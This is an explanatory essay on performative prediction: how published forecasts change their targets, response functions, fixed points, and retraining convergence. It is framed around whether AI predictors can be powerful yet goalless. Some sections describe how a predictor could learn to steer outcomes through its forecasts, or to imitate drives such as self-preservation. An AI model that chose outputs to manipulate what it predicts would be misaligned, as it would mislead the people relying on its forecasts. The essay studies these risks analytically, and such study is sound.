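# When a prediction changes what it predicts: forecast feedback and predictors without goals

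## Forecasts that can and cannot affect their targets

Forecast feedback is the effect of a prediction on the event it predicts. Some predictions have no such effect. For example, announcing a solar eclipse does not change when the Moon crosses the Sun. But if a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, depositors may read the story and withdraw their money, and a bank that would have stayed open may close. Economists and sociologists have studied such effects for about a century, and machine-learning researchers have done so since 2020 under the name performative prediction.

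The subject matters for AI safety because some researchers propose building very capable AI systems that only make predictions and have no goals. Weather models predict well and have no goals, which suggests that such systems are possible, but they may lack goals because their forecasts do not affect the weather, or because developers train them on records of past weather. At least the first explanation would not apply to a predictor of bank runs, elections or share prices, since its forecasts could affect the outcome.

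### From forecast to outcome

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), drew the same contrast with a comet and a bank. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. In Merton's story, the Last National Bank is solvent and flourishing until one Wednesday in 1932, when a rumor of insolvency brings depositors in to withdraw their money. The lines draw more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. As *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, points out, Merton made the bank up. His story therefore explains a mechanism but is not evidence of how often it operates.

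The forecast can contribute to the bank's failure through a chain of people who react to it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, place the start of that chain at the point where a person or a machine treats the prediction as credible. This can happen without good evidence, as when a reader defers to the forecaster's reputation or an office procedure uses whatever number the software produces. Eclipse forecasts are among the most credible forecasts, and people act on them, for instance by booking hotels, but none of those actions affects the Moon. The eclipse is therefore a causally isolated target, an outcome that stays the same whatever forecast anyone releases. The same forecast can change hotel occupancy on the day of the eclipse, so occupancy is not isolated.

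A domain is reflexive if releasing a forecast changes the outcome. A forecast of a bank run that nobody sees has no effect on the bank. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public predictions, which can change the course of events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the machine-learning work. A forecast can be public in this causal sense even if few people see it. If a hospital's software shows a risk estimate only to the nurses on one ward, and the nurses act on it, the estimate counts as public because their actions can affect the patient.

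### The response function

A single rule captures how an outcome depends on the forecast of it. Write $p$ for the released forecast, say the stated probability of a bank run, and $f(p)$ for the real probability of the run once people have seen $p$. The rule $f$ is the response function. (For a quantity such as a price, $f$ gives the value that follows the forecast instead of a probability.)

For an isolated target, $f$ is flat. If the real chance of rain tomorrow is 30 percent, it stays 30 percent whether the forecast is 10 percent or 90 percent.

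Where $f$ rises, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and the forecast is self-fulfilling. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a worked example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ of a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. They set

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

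A published forecast of 30 percent then leads to a real probability of about 25 percent, and a forecast of 80 percent leads to one of about 82 percent. The bank's books are the same in both cases.

Where $f$ falls, a higher forecast makes the event less likely, and the forecast is self-defeating. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case in which an intensive-care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of death exceeds 70 percent. Patients of a certain type die 90 percent of the time without the extra care and 20 percent of the time with it. A forecast of 80 percent triggers the care and lowers their chance of death to 20 percent, while a forecast of 30 percent leaves it at 90 percent because they get no extra care.

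| Released forecast | Chance of rain | Chance of a bank run (Oesterheld and colleagues) | Chance of death in intensive care (Hudson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 24.6% | 90% |
| 80% | 30% | 82.1% | 20% |
| 100% | 30% | 94.6% | 20% |

The bank forecast of 10 percent is exactly right after its release, which makes it a fixed point of $f$.

The slope of $f$ measures the strength of the influence. Near a forecast of 10 percent, the bank-run function has a slope of 0.4, so raising the published forecast by one point adds 0.4 points to the real probability. Near 60 percent the slope is about 1.2, so the same change adds about 1.2 points. A local slope can miss the influence, as in the hospital example, where $f$ is level on both sides of the 70 percent threshold but drops 70 points at the threshold. A forecaster who compared forecasts of 20 and 40 percent would find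 no influence. Isolation requires $f$ to be constant across every forecast that might be issued. Machine-learning theory has a corresponding measure that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call sensitivity, an upper bound on how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. A sensitivity of zero is the ordinary case, in which predictions do not affect the data.

A forecast can fulfil itself even when its readers understand how self-fulfilling prophecies work. Levmore argues in *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026) that if the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, a rational entrepreneur with this understanding will still put off building a marginal factory, because expecting other people to believe the Fed is reason enough to wait. Software produces both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions at scale. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the examples of a video service that predicts a visitor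 will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, and a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road and sends drivers there, which fills the road.

A rising $f$ covers more cases than Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires the prophecy to be false at first. For example, a forecast of a run on a bank that was already failing can still speed up the run. For scoring and training a predictor, the size of that effect matters more than whether the forecast was false at first.

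### Archived data and feedback data

In machine learning, a predictor is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Training sets these numbers using records that pair evidence with the outcome that followed. For each record, the training program computes the predictor's forecast and a penalty, called the loss, based on how far the forecast was from the outcome. If the loss is squared error, an 80 percent forecast of rain gives a loss of $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$ if it rains and $(0 - 0.8)^2 = 0.64$ if it stays dry. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over many records. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score from reporting its true belief, as long as the report cannot affect the outcome.

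Archived records date from before the model existed, so no setting of its parameters can change whether it rained in Lisbon on a given day in 1994. The loss can fall only if the forecasts match the records more closely.

Feedback data are records of what happened after the model's forecasts went out. In Hudson's hospital example, suppose developers first train a model on patients from the years before the unit used any forecasts. 90 percent of the patients in question died, so the model learns to output 90 percent. The unit starts using it, every such patient gets extra care, and 20 percent die. When developers retrain it from scratch on the new records, the model outputs 20 percent, the extra care stops, and deaths go back to 90 percent. Hudson notes that gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the model in small steps, would not settle either and would push the forecast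 back and forth across the 70 percent line.

In a self-fulfilling domain the problem is harder to see, because the new records agree with the forecast. King and Mertens describe software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols to the predicted area and record more crime there than they otherwise would have. The prediction then looks correct even if the underlying amount of crime never changed, so nothing in the data prompts a correction.

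Yet neither example involves a model that aims at anything. At each round the training program takes the latest records as given and fits them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the distinction exact. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ a candidate to replace it, and $D(\cdot)$ the data that follow a model's release. The candidate's average loss after its own release is then

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

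The term before the brackets is the loss on current data, and lowering it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the candidate's effect on the world, and lowering it is steering. Ordinary retraining works only on the learning term. In the discussion of the online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one contributor accepts that a procedure that minimized the whole sum would select for the kind of agent the post warns about. But the contributor objects that this is very hard to do, because it requires reasoning about a model's effects on its own future data.

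A company can more easily end up with a predictor that steers outcomes if it releases several versions, waits, and keeps the most accurate one. Nobody has to reason about each version's effect on the world, because the comparison already includes it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out this practice in its design for a safe predictor, along with more obvious rewards for real-world effects. So "trained on feedback data" can mean learning from data that earlier forecasts affected or selecting among released versions, and only the selection directly rewards steering.

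When $f$ is flat, the bracketed term is zero. For example, a weather service can retrain its model every night on the day's weather, or choose among ten released versions by their later accuracy, and its forecasts will not have affected the weather used in either case.

### The existence-proof argument

Researchers have no settled definition of a goal for AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature, to a chess engine that pursues checkmate, to a person who chooses and revises goals over decades. As a rough working definition, a predictor has a goal if it chooses its outputs because of what they bring about. Suppose a model outputs a 90 percent chance of a bank run. If it does so because the evidence resembles past runs, it has no goal in this sense. It has one if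 it outputs 90 percent because publishing that figure will make a run nearly certain, and near-certain events are easy to score well on. The output could be the same in both cases, so a test would have to look at how the output changes when only its effects change.

A system can predict consequences without having a goal. Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on the idea that an honest predictor may model planners and deceivers, and even forecast the effects of its own answers, without choosing answers to bring about those effects.

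One powerful predictor without goals is enough to refute the claim that powerful prediction always requires goals, and such systems already exist. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of AI systems that simulate their surroundings, notes that a weather emulator can model how the atmosphere evolves over long stretches with no planner inside it. The survey treats planning and acting as a separate capability that only some systems have. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists protein-structure prediction among the narrow tasks at which AI already does significantly better than people. A model trained on archived data cannot change that data to match its forecasts, so training has no opportunity to reinforce a habit of influencing outcomes.

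This seems right as a reply to the universal claim. High skill alone would not show that a system lacks goals, since the same 2025 list includes chess programs, which choose moves for what the moves lead to. Extending the argument from weather and proteins to predictors of markets, elections or everything at once is harder, because it requires a reason why weather models lack goals that also applies to those predictors.

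In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, trained on historical data in which its own answers never affected the outcome. Two kinds of model can fit these data equally well: one that forecasts the world as it will be after the answer is published, and one that forecasts the world as it would have been had the oracle stayed silent. The two give the same forecast for an eclipse, but they differ on a bank run as soon as the forecast is published, and training doesn't determine which kind of model results. Worse, a model that takes its own influence into account has some room to select which outcome to make true. Hudson lists this shift from historical data to a world the model can influence as one of four ways a predictor could come to exploit its effects, even if nobody trained it to.

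The archive's subject may also matter. Unlike barometer readings, human writing describes people with aims, and Bengio and colleagues warn that language models trained to predict the next word in such writing may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. A text archive is as fixed as a weather archive, so if they are right, fixed data do not guarantee a predictor without goals.

We cannot tell from today's weather models whether they lack goals because their target is isolated from their forecasts, because they are trained on archived data, or both. They meet both conditions, and even fresh weather data would carry no trace of their forecasts. Reflexive domains, where forecasts can affect their targets, are more informative because developers can keep a model's influence out of its training or let it in. If the isolated target explains the absence of goals, a bank-run predictor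 loses its protection when its first forecast is published, however carefully developers chose its training data. If the archived data explains it, the same predictor could keep publishing safely as long as developers used nothing that followed its forecasts to train or select it.

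## How isolated weather and astronomy forecasts are

Whether a weather model can affect its target depends on which target its developers choose. A hurricane forecast covers the storm's path and wind speed, which households can't change. But people who expect the storm can board up their windows or leave, and hospitals can bring in generators, so the damage and the number of deaths depend partly on the forecast.

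### Hurricane winds and hurricane damage

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, estimated this effect for all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For every county and storm, they reconstructed what the National Hurricane Center had predicted one to three days before landfall. They averaged the winds implied by 1,000 variants of the official forecast, which differ by errors drawn from the previous five years of forecasts.

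Counties forecast to have hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties forecast to have weaker winds, or over $300 more per person. The money paid for evacuations and temporary levees, among other things. However, the federal records do not include dates, so some of it may have paid for search and rescue after landfall, in response to the storm rather than the forecast.

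The damage estimate relies on forecast errors instead. If forecasts had no effect on damage, two counties with the same wind and rain should suffer about equally, even if forecasters predicted the wind correctly in one and underestimated it in the other. Molina and Rudik found that a county suffered $220 million more damage when the wind forecast was 10 meters per second too low than it would have with a perfect forecast. An error of that size is up to two categories on the usual five-category scale. The additional damage was over $5,500 per person, with each death counted as a loss of $9.39 million.

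Some of the $220 million may be due to the storms themselves. Forecasters tend to underestimate hurricanes that strengthen suddenly, as Katrina did just before landfall in 2005, and those storms may be worse in ways that a county's average wind and rainfall don't capture, such as storm surge, for which the study has no direct data. But the spending and damage results are consistent with each other, and Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per storm.

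So the response function is flat for wind but falls for damage, because forecasts of stronger wind lead people to take more precautions. One computer model could supply both forecasts. As with the intensive-care model, its damage forecasts would be too high if its warnings were better than those in its training records.

A hurricane forecast can't protect anyone if it is never released, and even a public forecast may have no effect on some outcomes. Molina and Rudik cite research in which annual forecasts of the hurricane season did not seem to affect option prices.

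### Chaos and usable influence

Strictly speaking, even the weather is not isolated from its forecasts. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state grow until they change the weather over whole continents. The heat a computer gives off depends very slightly on which forecast it displays, and a reader who goes back for an umbrella stirs the air in the hall. Some weeks later, these small disturbances will have changed which days it rains.

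Nobody can use this influence, and a toy model shows why. Suppose that a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes the atmosphere, and that it rains whenever $x$ is at least one half. Each day the number doubles and loses any whole part:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

Two starting values that differ by a small amount $\delta$ will differ by $2^n\delta$ after $n$ days, until the gap covers the whole range. If the forecaster's instruments measure $x$ to within $10^{-3}$, the measurement error covers the whole range after about 10 days, and the forecaster can no longer predict whether it will rain. If the choice between two forecasts shifts $x$ by $10^{-10}$, that shift takes about 33 days to grow as large. By the time the choice of forecast determines whether it rains, the forecaster has been unable to predict the weather for more than three weeks, and so cannot tell which forecast would bring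 rain.

A faster computer would not help, because errors in measuring the atmosphere grow at the same rate as the forecast's effect on it. To steer the weather through its forecasts, a forecaster would have to measure the atmosphere precisely enough to detect changes smaller than those its own forecast causes. It would also have to account for every other disturbance of that size, including the air moved by other people's umbrellas.

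Training cannot exploit the influence either. It could reinforce a way of influencing the weather only if doing so repeatedly lowered the error. Whether a given forecast makes rain more or less likely depends on digits of $x$ that no instrument recorded, so the effects average out to zero over many occasions. If a weather service released ten versions of a model and kept the most accurate, chaos would have helped some versions and hurt others by luck that would not carry over to the next year. The response function gives the probability of rain, so it stays flat even though the forecast changes which days are wet.

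Larger interventions can have a known direction. Aircraft crews use forecasts to choose which clouds to seed with silver iodide to bring on rain. The response function for rain under those clouds is flat only to the extent that seeding fails, and researchers still dispute how well seeding works.

### Climate projections

People can't react to a forecast of tomorrow's weather in time to change the weather. A climate projection covers decades, so governments have time to respond by cutting emissions, which would reduce warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that the world would be about 1.4°C warmer at the end of this century than in 1850–1900 if emissions were very low, and about 4.4°C warmer if they were very high.

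Each of those figures is conditional on a path of emissions. Publishing them does not change how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, so they are about as isolated as a forecast of tomorrow's rain. An unconditional forecast of the temperature in 2090 is less isolated, because an alarming one could encourage policies that make it wrong.

It is hard to say how much projections have changed emissions so far. Molina and Rudik could compare many counties where forecasters had made different errors, but there is only one planet, and nobody can observe what its emissions would have been without the projections.

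The long wait also delays any training signal that could reward a predictor for influencing its target. Developers who scored a predictor on the temperature in 2090 would not have the score until then, and the predictor could by that time have influenced the climate for decades.

### Eclipses and asteroids

Asteroid impacts used to be as isolated from their forecasts as eclipses are, because nobody could move an asteroid or the Moon. People could have saved lives by evacuating the impact area, but the asteroid would still have hit.

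That changed in September 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a danger to Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success.

How far an asteroid can be deflected depends on the length of the warning. The crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimeters per second. If we ignore the way an orbit can amplify a push, the same change would move an asteroid about 23 kilometers in 100 days and about 850 kilometers in ten years. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers. With 100 days' notice, a forecast of an impact at the center of Earth's disk would therefore be nearly as isolated as a forecast of an eclipse. It would be less isolated with decades of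 notice, or with a lighter asteroid and a heavier spacecraft.

Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in exactly 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The forecast alarms an engineer, who invents a technology that does. Harel classes this as a reaction that no forecaster could have anticipated, because it depends on someone's creativity. Space agencies now know one way to push an asteroid, from NASA's DART mission, so part of the reaction to a real forecast would be easier to anticipate.

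It is easy to mistake better information for a self-defeating forecast, as the warnings about asteroid 2024 YR4 show. Astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024 and calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance reached 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025, and the European Space Agency's reached 2.8 percent. By February 24, NASA's estimate had fallen to 0.004 percent, because the warning had led more astronomers to observe the asteroid and their measurements had narrowed down its orbit. The orbit itself had not changed, though someone who saw only the headlines might have concluded that the warning had averted the danger.

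If the estimate had kept rising, governments would have had more than seven years to prepare a deflection. For an asteroid like this one, the response function is probably flat at low forecasts, which lead only to more observation, and drops at forecasts high enough to justify a mission. Someone who compared forecasts of 1 and 3 percent would miss the forecast's influence, as in the intensive-care example.

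### The dispute between Buck and Grünbaum

In his 1948 essay, Merton concluded from his examples of the comet and the bank that self-fulfilling prophecy is "peculiar to human affairs" and absent from nature. Wikipedia's article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes a version of the passage that limits the claim to nature "untouched by human hands", a phrase that is not in the 1948 text. With that limit, people could deflect an asteroid without contradicting the claim.

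The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1956 with the example of a homing missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target on its present course and sends it new instructions. The missile then changes course and hits the target, so the prediction is false. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from a case in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat, farmers respond by planting something else, and the glut never comes.

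Another philosopher, Roger Buck, answered in a 1963 paper called *Reflexive Predictions*. As Harel sets out his definition, a prediction is reflexive if four conditions hold:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publicity had been different, for example if the forecaster had kept it private.
2. The publicity was necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that affected the outcome.
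3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

Buck argued that the missile fails this test because it follows orders and has no beliefs to act on.

In the same issue of the journal, Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions as a sound way to pick out reflexive predictions in the social sciences. But he defended his missile example, which he had offered against Merton's claim, not Buck's definition. Buck replied that the two seemed to be engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

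Buck seems to have been defining a kind of human reaction, while Grünbaum was asking whether a prediction can change its own outcome without one. Grünbaum's question is the relevant one for training and scoring a predictor. The missile's path depends on the computer's prediction, and whether the missile believes anything makes no difference to the computer's accuracy. Buck's fourth condition would also exclude many ordinary cases. For example, evacuations before a hurricane are routine and forecasters expect them, but they still change the number of deaths.

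Harel separates two claims that the dispute had treated as one. He rejects the first, that only the social sciences face such reactions, because predictions in physics or zoology can cause them too. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organizations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its list of endangered animals. We can't tell from the change of status how much the forecasts contributed, but the example is real, unlike the asteroid in Harel's paper.

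The second claim is that such reactions occur only where people are involved. Harel concludes that they require agents, meaning things that can act on beliefs, and that in practice the agents have so far been people. This follows from a definition that, like Buck's, requires belief, but a response function doesn't require it. If a program acts on a forecast automatically, the outcome can depend on the forecast without any person involved. Keeping people from reading a predictor's output is therefore not enough to isolate its target.

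A definition can also be too broad. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn contrasted predictions about people with the *Nautical Almanac*, whose tables do not disturb the planets. Stenner (1963), in *Paradox, Prediction and Self-Vitiating Hypotheses*, replies that in the space age someone could write out a prediction of Mars's orbit by exploding cobalt bombs near the planet, and the explosions might then move Mars. He also cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel's example of an anti-aircraft gun, in which the signals carrying a correct calculation to the gun disturb its aim.

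In Stenner's example, the bombs would push Mars whatever they spelled. The forecaster could affect the orbit by choosing whether to publish, but would gain little from choosing one forecast over another, since the push would be much the same for each. The missile is a better analogy for the wheat market, because the content of the prediction determines how the missile turns. A predictor that must answer every question can influence events only through the content of its answers, and the response function measures that influence.

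Later philosophers loosened the definition, then made it a matter of degree. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, recounts that Romanos dropped the reference to beliefs in 1973 and asked only whether the way a prediction was formulated and spread helped make it true or false. Kopec argues that this is still too strict if it means that releasing the prediction must be enough to reverse the result, since chance plays some part in almost every social outcome. He calls a prediction weakly reflexive if releasing it changes the probability of the event. Predictions of hurricane damage and of a deflectable asteroid's impact fit this definition more easily than one that requires certainty.

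Kopec also shows what a scientist loses when the target is not isolated. Three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by flipping coins. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins three-quarters of the time when the theory is true and one-quarter when it is false. X's victory is therefore three times as likely if the theory is true, which makes it fairly good evidence for the theory.

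If the analyst announces the prediction and B responds by voting for X, X is certain to win when the theory is true and has a one-half chance when it is false, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2. In two other versions, where the voters react differently, the ratio becomes 4 or three-quarters. When it is three-quarters, a correct prediction counts against the theory that produced it. If announcing the prediction is enough to bring about the result, the ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence for or against the theory. An eclipse, by contrast, is equally good evidence for the astronomer's theory whether or not anyone heard the forecast.

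## Whether a published forecast can come true

Publishing a forecast of next year's wheat price may make it wrong, because farmers who read it may plant more or less wheat and so change the price. If every corrected forecast set off a new reaction that made it wrong too, no published forecast could be right, and there would be no point in training a predictor for accuracy in domains where forecasts affect outcomes.

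### Morgenstern's claim and the replies of 1954

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern attacked the economic forecasting services of his day, including Harvard's, in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928). His central claim, quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Professor Moriarty pursuing Sherlock Holmes. If Moriarty predicts that Holmes will take the train to Dover, Holmes gets off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects him to get off early, Holmes stays on, and the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern thought the problem would be worse in a whole economy, where far more than two people are guessing at each other's guesses.

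Unlike Holmes, who wants to prove Moriarty wrong, farmers only want a good price for their wheat, so their reaction to a forecast won't make it wrong if the forecast already allows for that reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani made this argument about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and the economist Herbert Simon made it about elections the same year. Simon considered voters who move to the candidate forecast to win (a bandwagon effect) and voters who move to the one forecast to lose (an underdog effect).

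Suppose candidate A would get 52 percent of the vote if no forecast were published, but loses half a point for every point a published forecast puts A above 50 percent. If a pollster publishes 52 percent, A will get 51 percent and the forecast will be wrong. A forecast of 51.3 percent would be right, because it would lower A's share by about 0.7 points.

The general proof works for any response function $f$ that is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps, and whose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. The graph does not have to be a straight line like this one.

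1. Let $g(p) = f(p) - p$, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.
2. At $p = 0$ the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so $g(0) \ge 0$.
3. At $p = 1$ the outcome cannot be higher than the forecast, so $g(1) \le 0$.
4. If $g$ is zero at either end, that forecast is correct. If not, $g$ starts above zero and ends below it. A continuous function cannot do this without passing through zero, so there is some $p^*$ with $f(p^*) = p^*$.

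Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing exercise. You can't move a pencil from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the rising diagonal, leaving the square or lifting the pencil. For several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology gives the same result.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of forecasting in society are present even when the forecast is kept private. An economist who could work out what would happen, including how people would react to a forecast, could also find a figure that would come true after it was published.

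### Reactions that jump

If $f$ jumps, its graph can get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. In Hudson's intensive-care example, where the death rate drops from 90 to 20 percent once the forecast passes 70 percent, no single forecast is right.

Suppose instead that the hospital phases in the extra care, giving it to none of these patients at a forecast of 69 percent, to all of them at 71 percent, and to a growing share as the forecast rises between those values. Now $f$ is continuous and a correct forecast exists, at about 69.6 percent. But $f$ is so steep there that a forecast one-tenth of a point higher would be wrong by 3.6 points.

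Jumps are common wherever an organization acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than their forecasts suggest, because the help starts at that level.

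The physicist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. This is correct, but it matters less for vote shares than it may seem. Suppose that in an electorate of a million, changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than 100 votes. The steps of the proof then show that some forecast is right to within 50 votes. The objection is much stronger against a forecast that only names the winner, because no name is correct if naming A makes B win and naming B makes A win.

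*Fixed points and free will*, an online post, makes a related point about individuals who read a forecast of their own behavior and then act with certain probabilities. If those probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, some forecast will be correct. The post acknowledges that this result depends entirely on the assumption of continuity. For example, if Holmes chose his station by tossing a coin, Moriarty could publish a correct forecast of the probabilities.

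Whether real people react smoothly to a forecast is therefore an empirical question that no theorem can settle. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a similar argument against Simon, that the burden of his proof is not really mathematical. I think the 1954 result refutes Morgenstern's claim that published forecasts inevitably fail, but it doesn't show that one can come true in any particular market or election.

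### What the forecaster has to know

A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if voters react half as strongly as the pollster assumed, the published forecast of 51.3 percent leads to a result of about 51.7 percent. The error is small because the assumed reaction was mild.

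Errors can also persist. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of the model by Rothschild, in which farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price. With a perfect public forecast, and under certain stability conditions, the price swings less and less until it settles. With an imperfect forecast, the price never reaches equilibrium.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

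### Retraining on the latest data

A forecaster who doesn't know $f$ can publish a forecast, see what happens and use the result as the next forecast. Retraining a model on the latest data does the same thing when the loss is squared error, because the average outcome is the single number that minimizes squared error.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe drivers leaving a concert whose navigation app sends so many of them down a small country road that it is no longer the fastest route. To put numbers on this, let $p$ be the share of drivers that the app forecasts for the country road, and suppose that the share who then take it is

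$$f(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p.$$

If the app forecasts an empty road, 90 percent of drivers take it. If developers retrain the app after each concert on that night's traffic, the next forecast is 90 percent, and 36 percent of drivers take the road. The forecasts that follow are 36, 68.4 and 48.96 percent, and they eventually settle at the fixed point, 56.25 percent.

They settle because of the slope. When $f$ is a straight line with slope $s$ and fixed point $p^*$,

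$$f(p) - p^* = s\,(p - p^*),$$

so each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $s$. Here $s = -0.6$, so the forecast lands on the other side of 56.25 percent each time, 40 percent closer than before.

If drivers react more strongly, for example with $f(p) = 1.1 - 1.2p$ (cut off at 0 and 1), the fixed point is 50 percent, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. A first forecast of 60 percent is followed by forecasts of 38 percent and then 64.4 percent. From the ninth retraining onward, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 percent.

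| Concert | Slope −0.6, latest night only | Slope −1.2, latest night only | Slope −1.2, all nights so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 36% | 64.4% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 32.7% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 70.7% | 50.1% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 25.1% | 50.1% |

In the last column, the developers retrain on every concert so far instead of only the latest. Each new concert then has less influence on the forecast, and the forecasts settle even though drivers overreact as much as before. So even when a correct forecast exists, whether retraining finds it can depend on the method.

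### The convergence theorem

Real models have many parameters and make a different forecast for each person or road, and they may not be flexible enough to get every forecast right. Machine-learning researchers therefore use a broader idea than the fixed point. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that appear after its release, no other available model would have a lower loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers can check this by retraining the model on those data and seeing whether it changes.

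Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The three quantities have the following meanings.

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity: if the parameters move by a distance $d$, the data shift by at most $\varepsilon d$. The theorem measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points would have to move to turn one data set into the other.
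- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. Training follows the slope of the loss downhill, and $\beta$ limits how much that slope can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

To see why the condition works, suppose two models whose parameters are a distance $d$ apart are released separately. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the average slope of the loss differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The loss curves enough that this change moves its minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Retraining moves each model to the minimum for its own data, so the retrained models are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the originals.

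If that factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged. After $k$ rounds, the distance to that model is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^k$ times the initial distance. In the concert example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the slope, 0.6, so the factor is 0.6, as in the table.

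Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that dropping any one of the assumptions can make retraining fail. One example is a loss that is a straight line in the parameter instead of a bowl. The lowest loss is then at one end of the permitted range, and the sign of the data determines which end. A positive parameter makes the data slightly positive, which moves the next parameter to the negative end, and a negative parameter does the opposite. The model therefore jumps between the two ends forever, however weak its influence on the data.

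Stronger feedback also makes the search harder. With one number to forecast, a developer who can test forecasts can find a crossing of the diagonal by repeatedly halving the search interval. With many parameters, there may be no such shortcut. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game that no player would gain by changing alone. Computer scientists know of no fast method for finding one. The problem remains this hard even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model.

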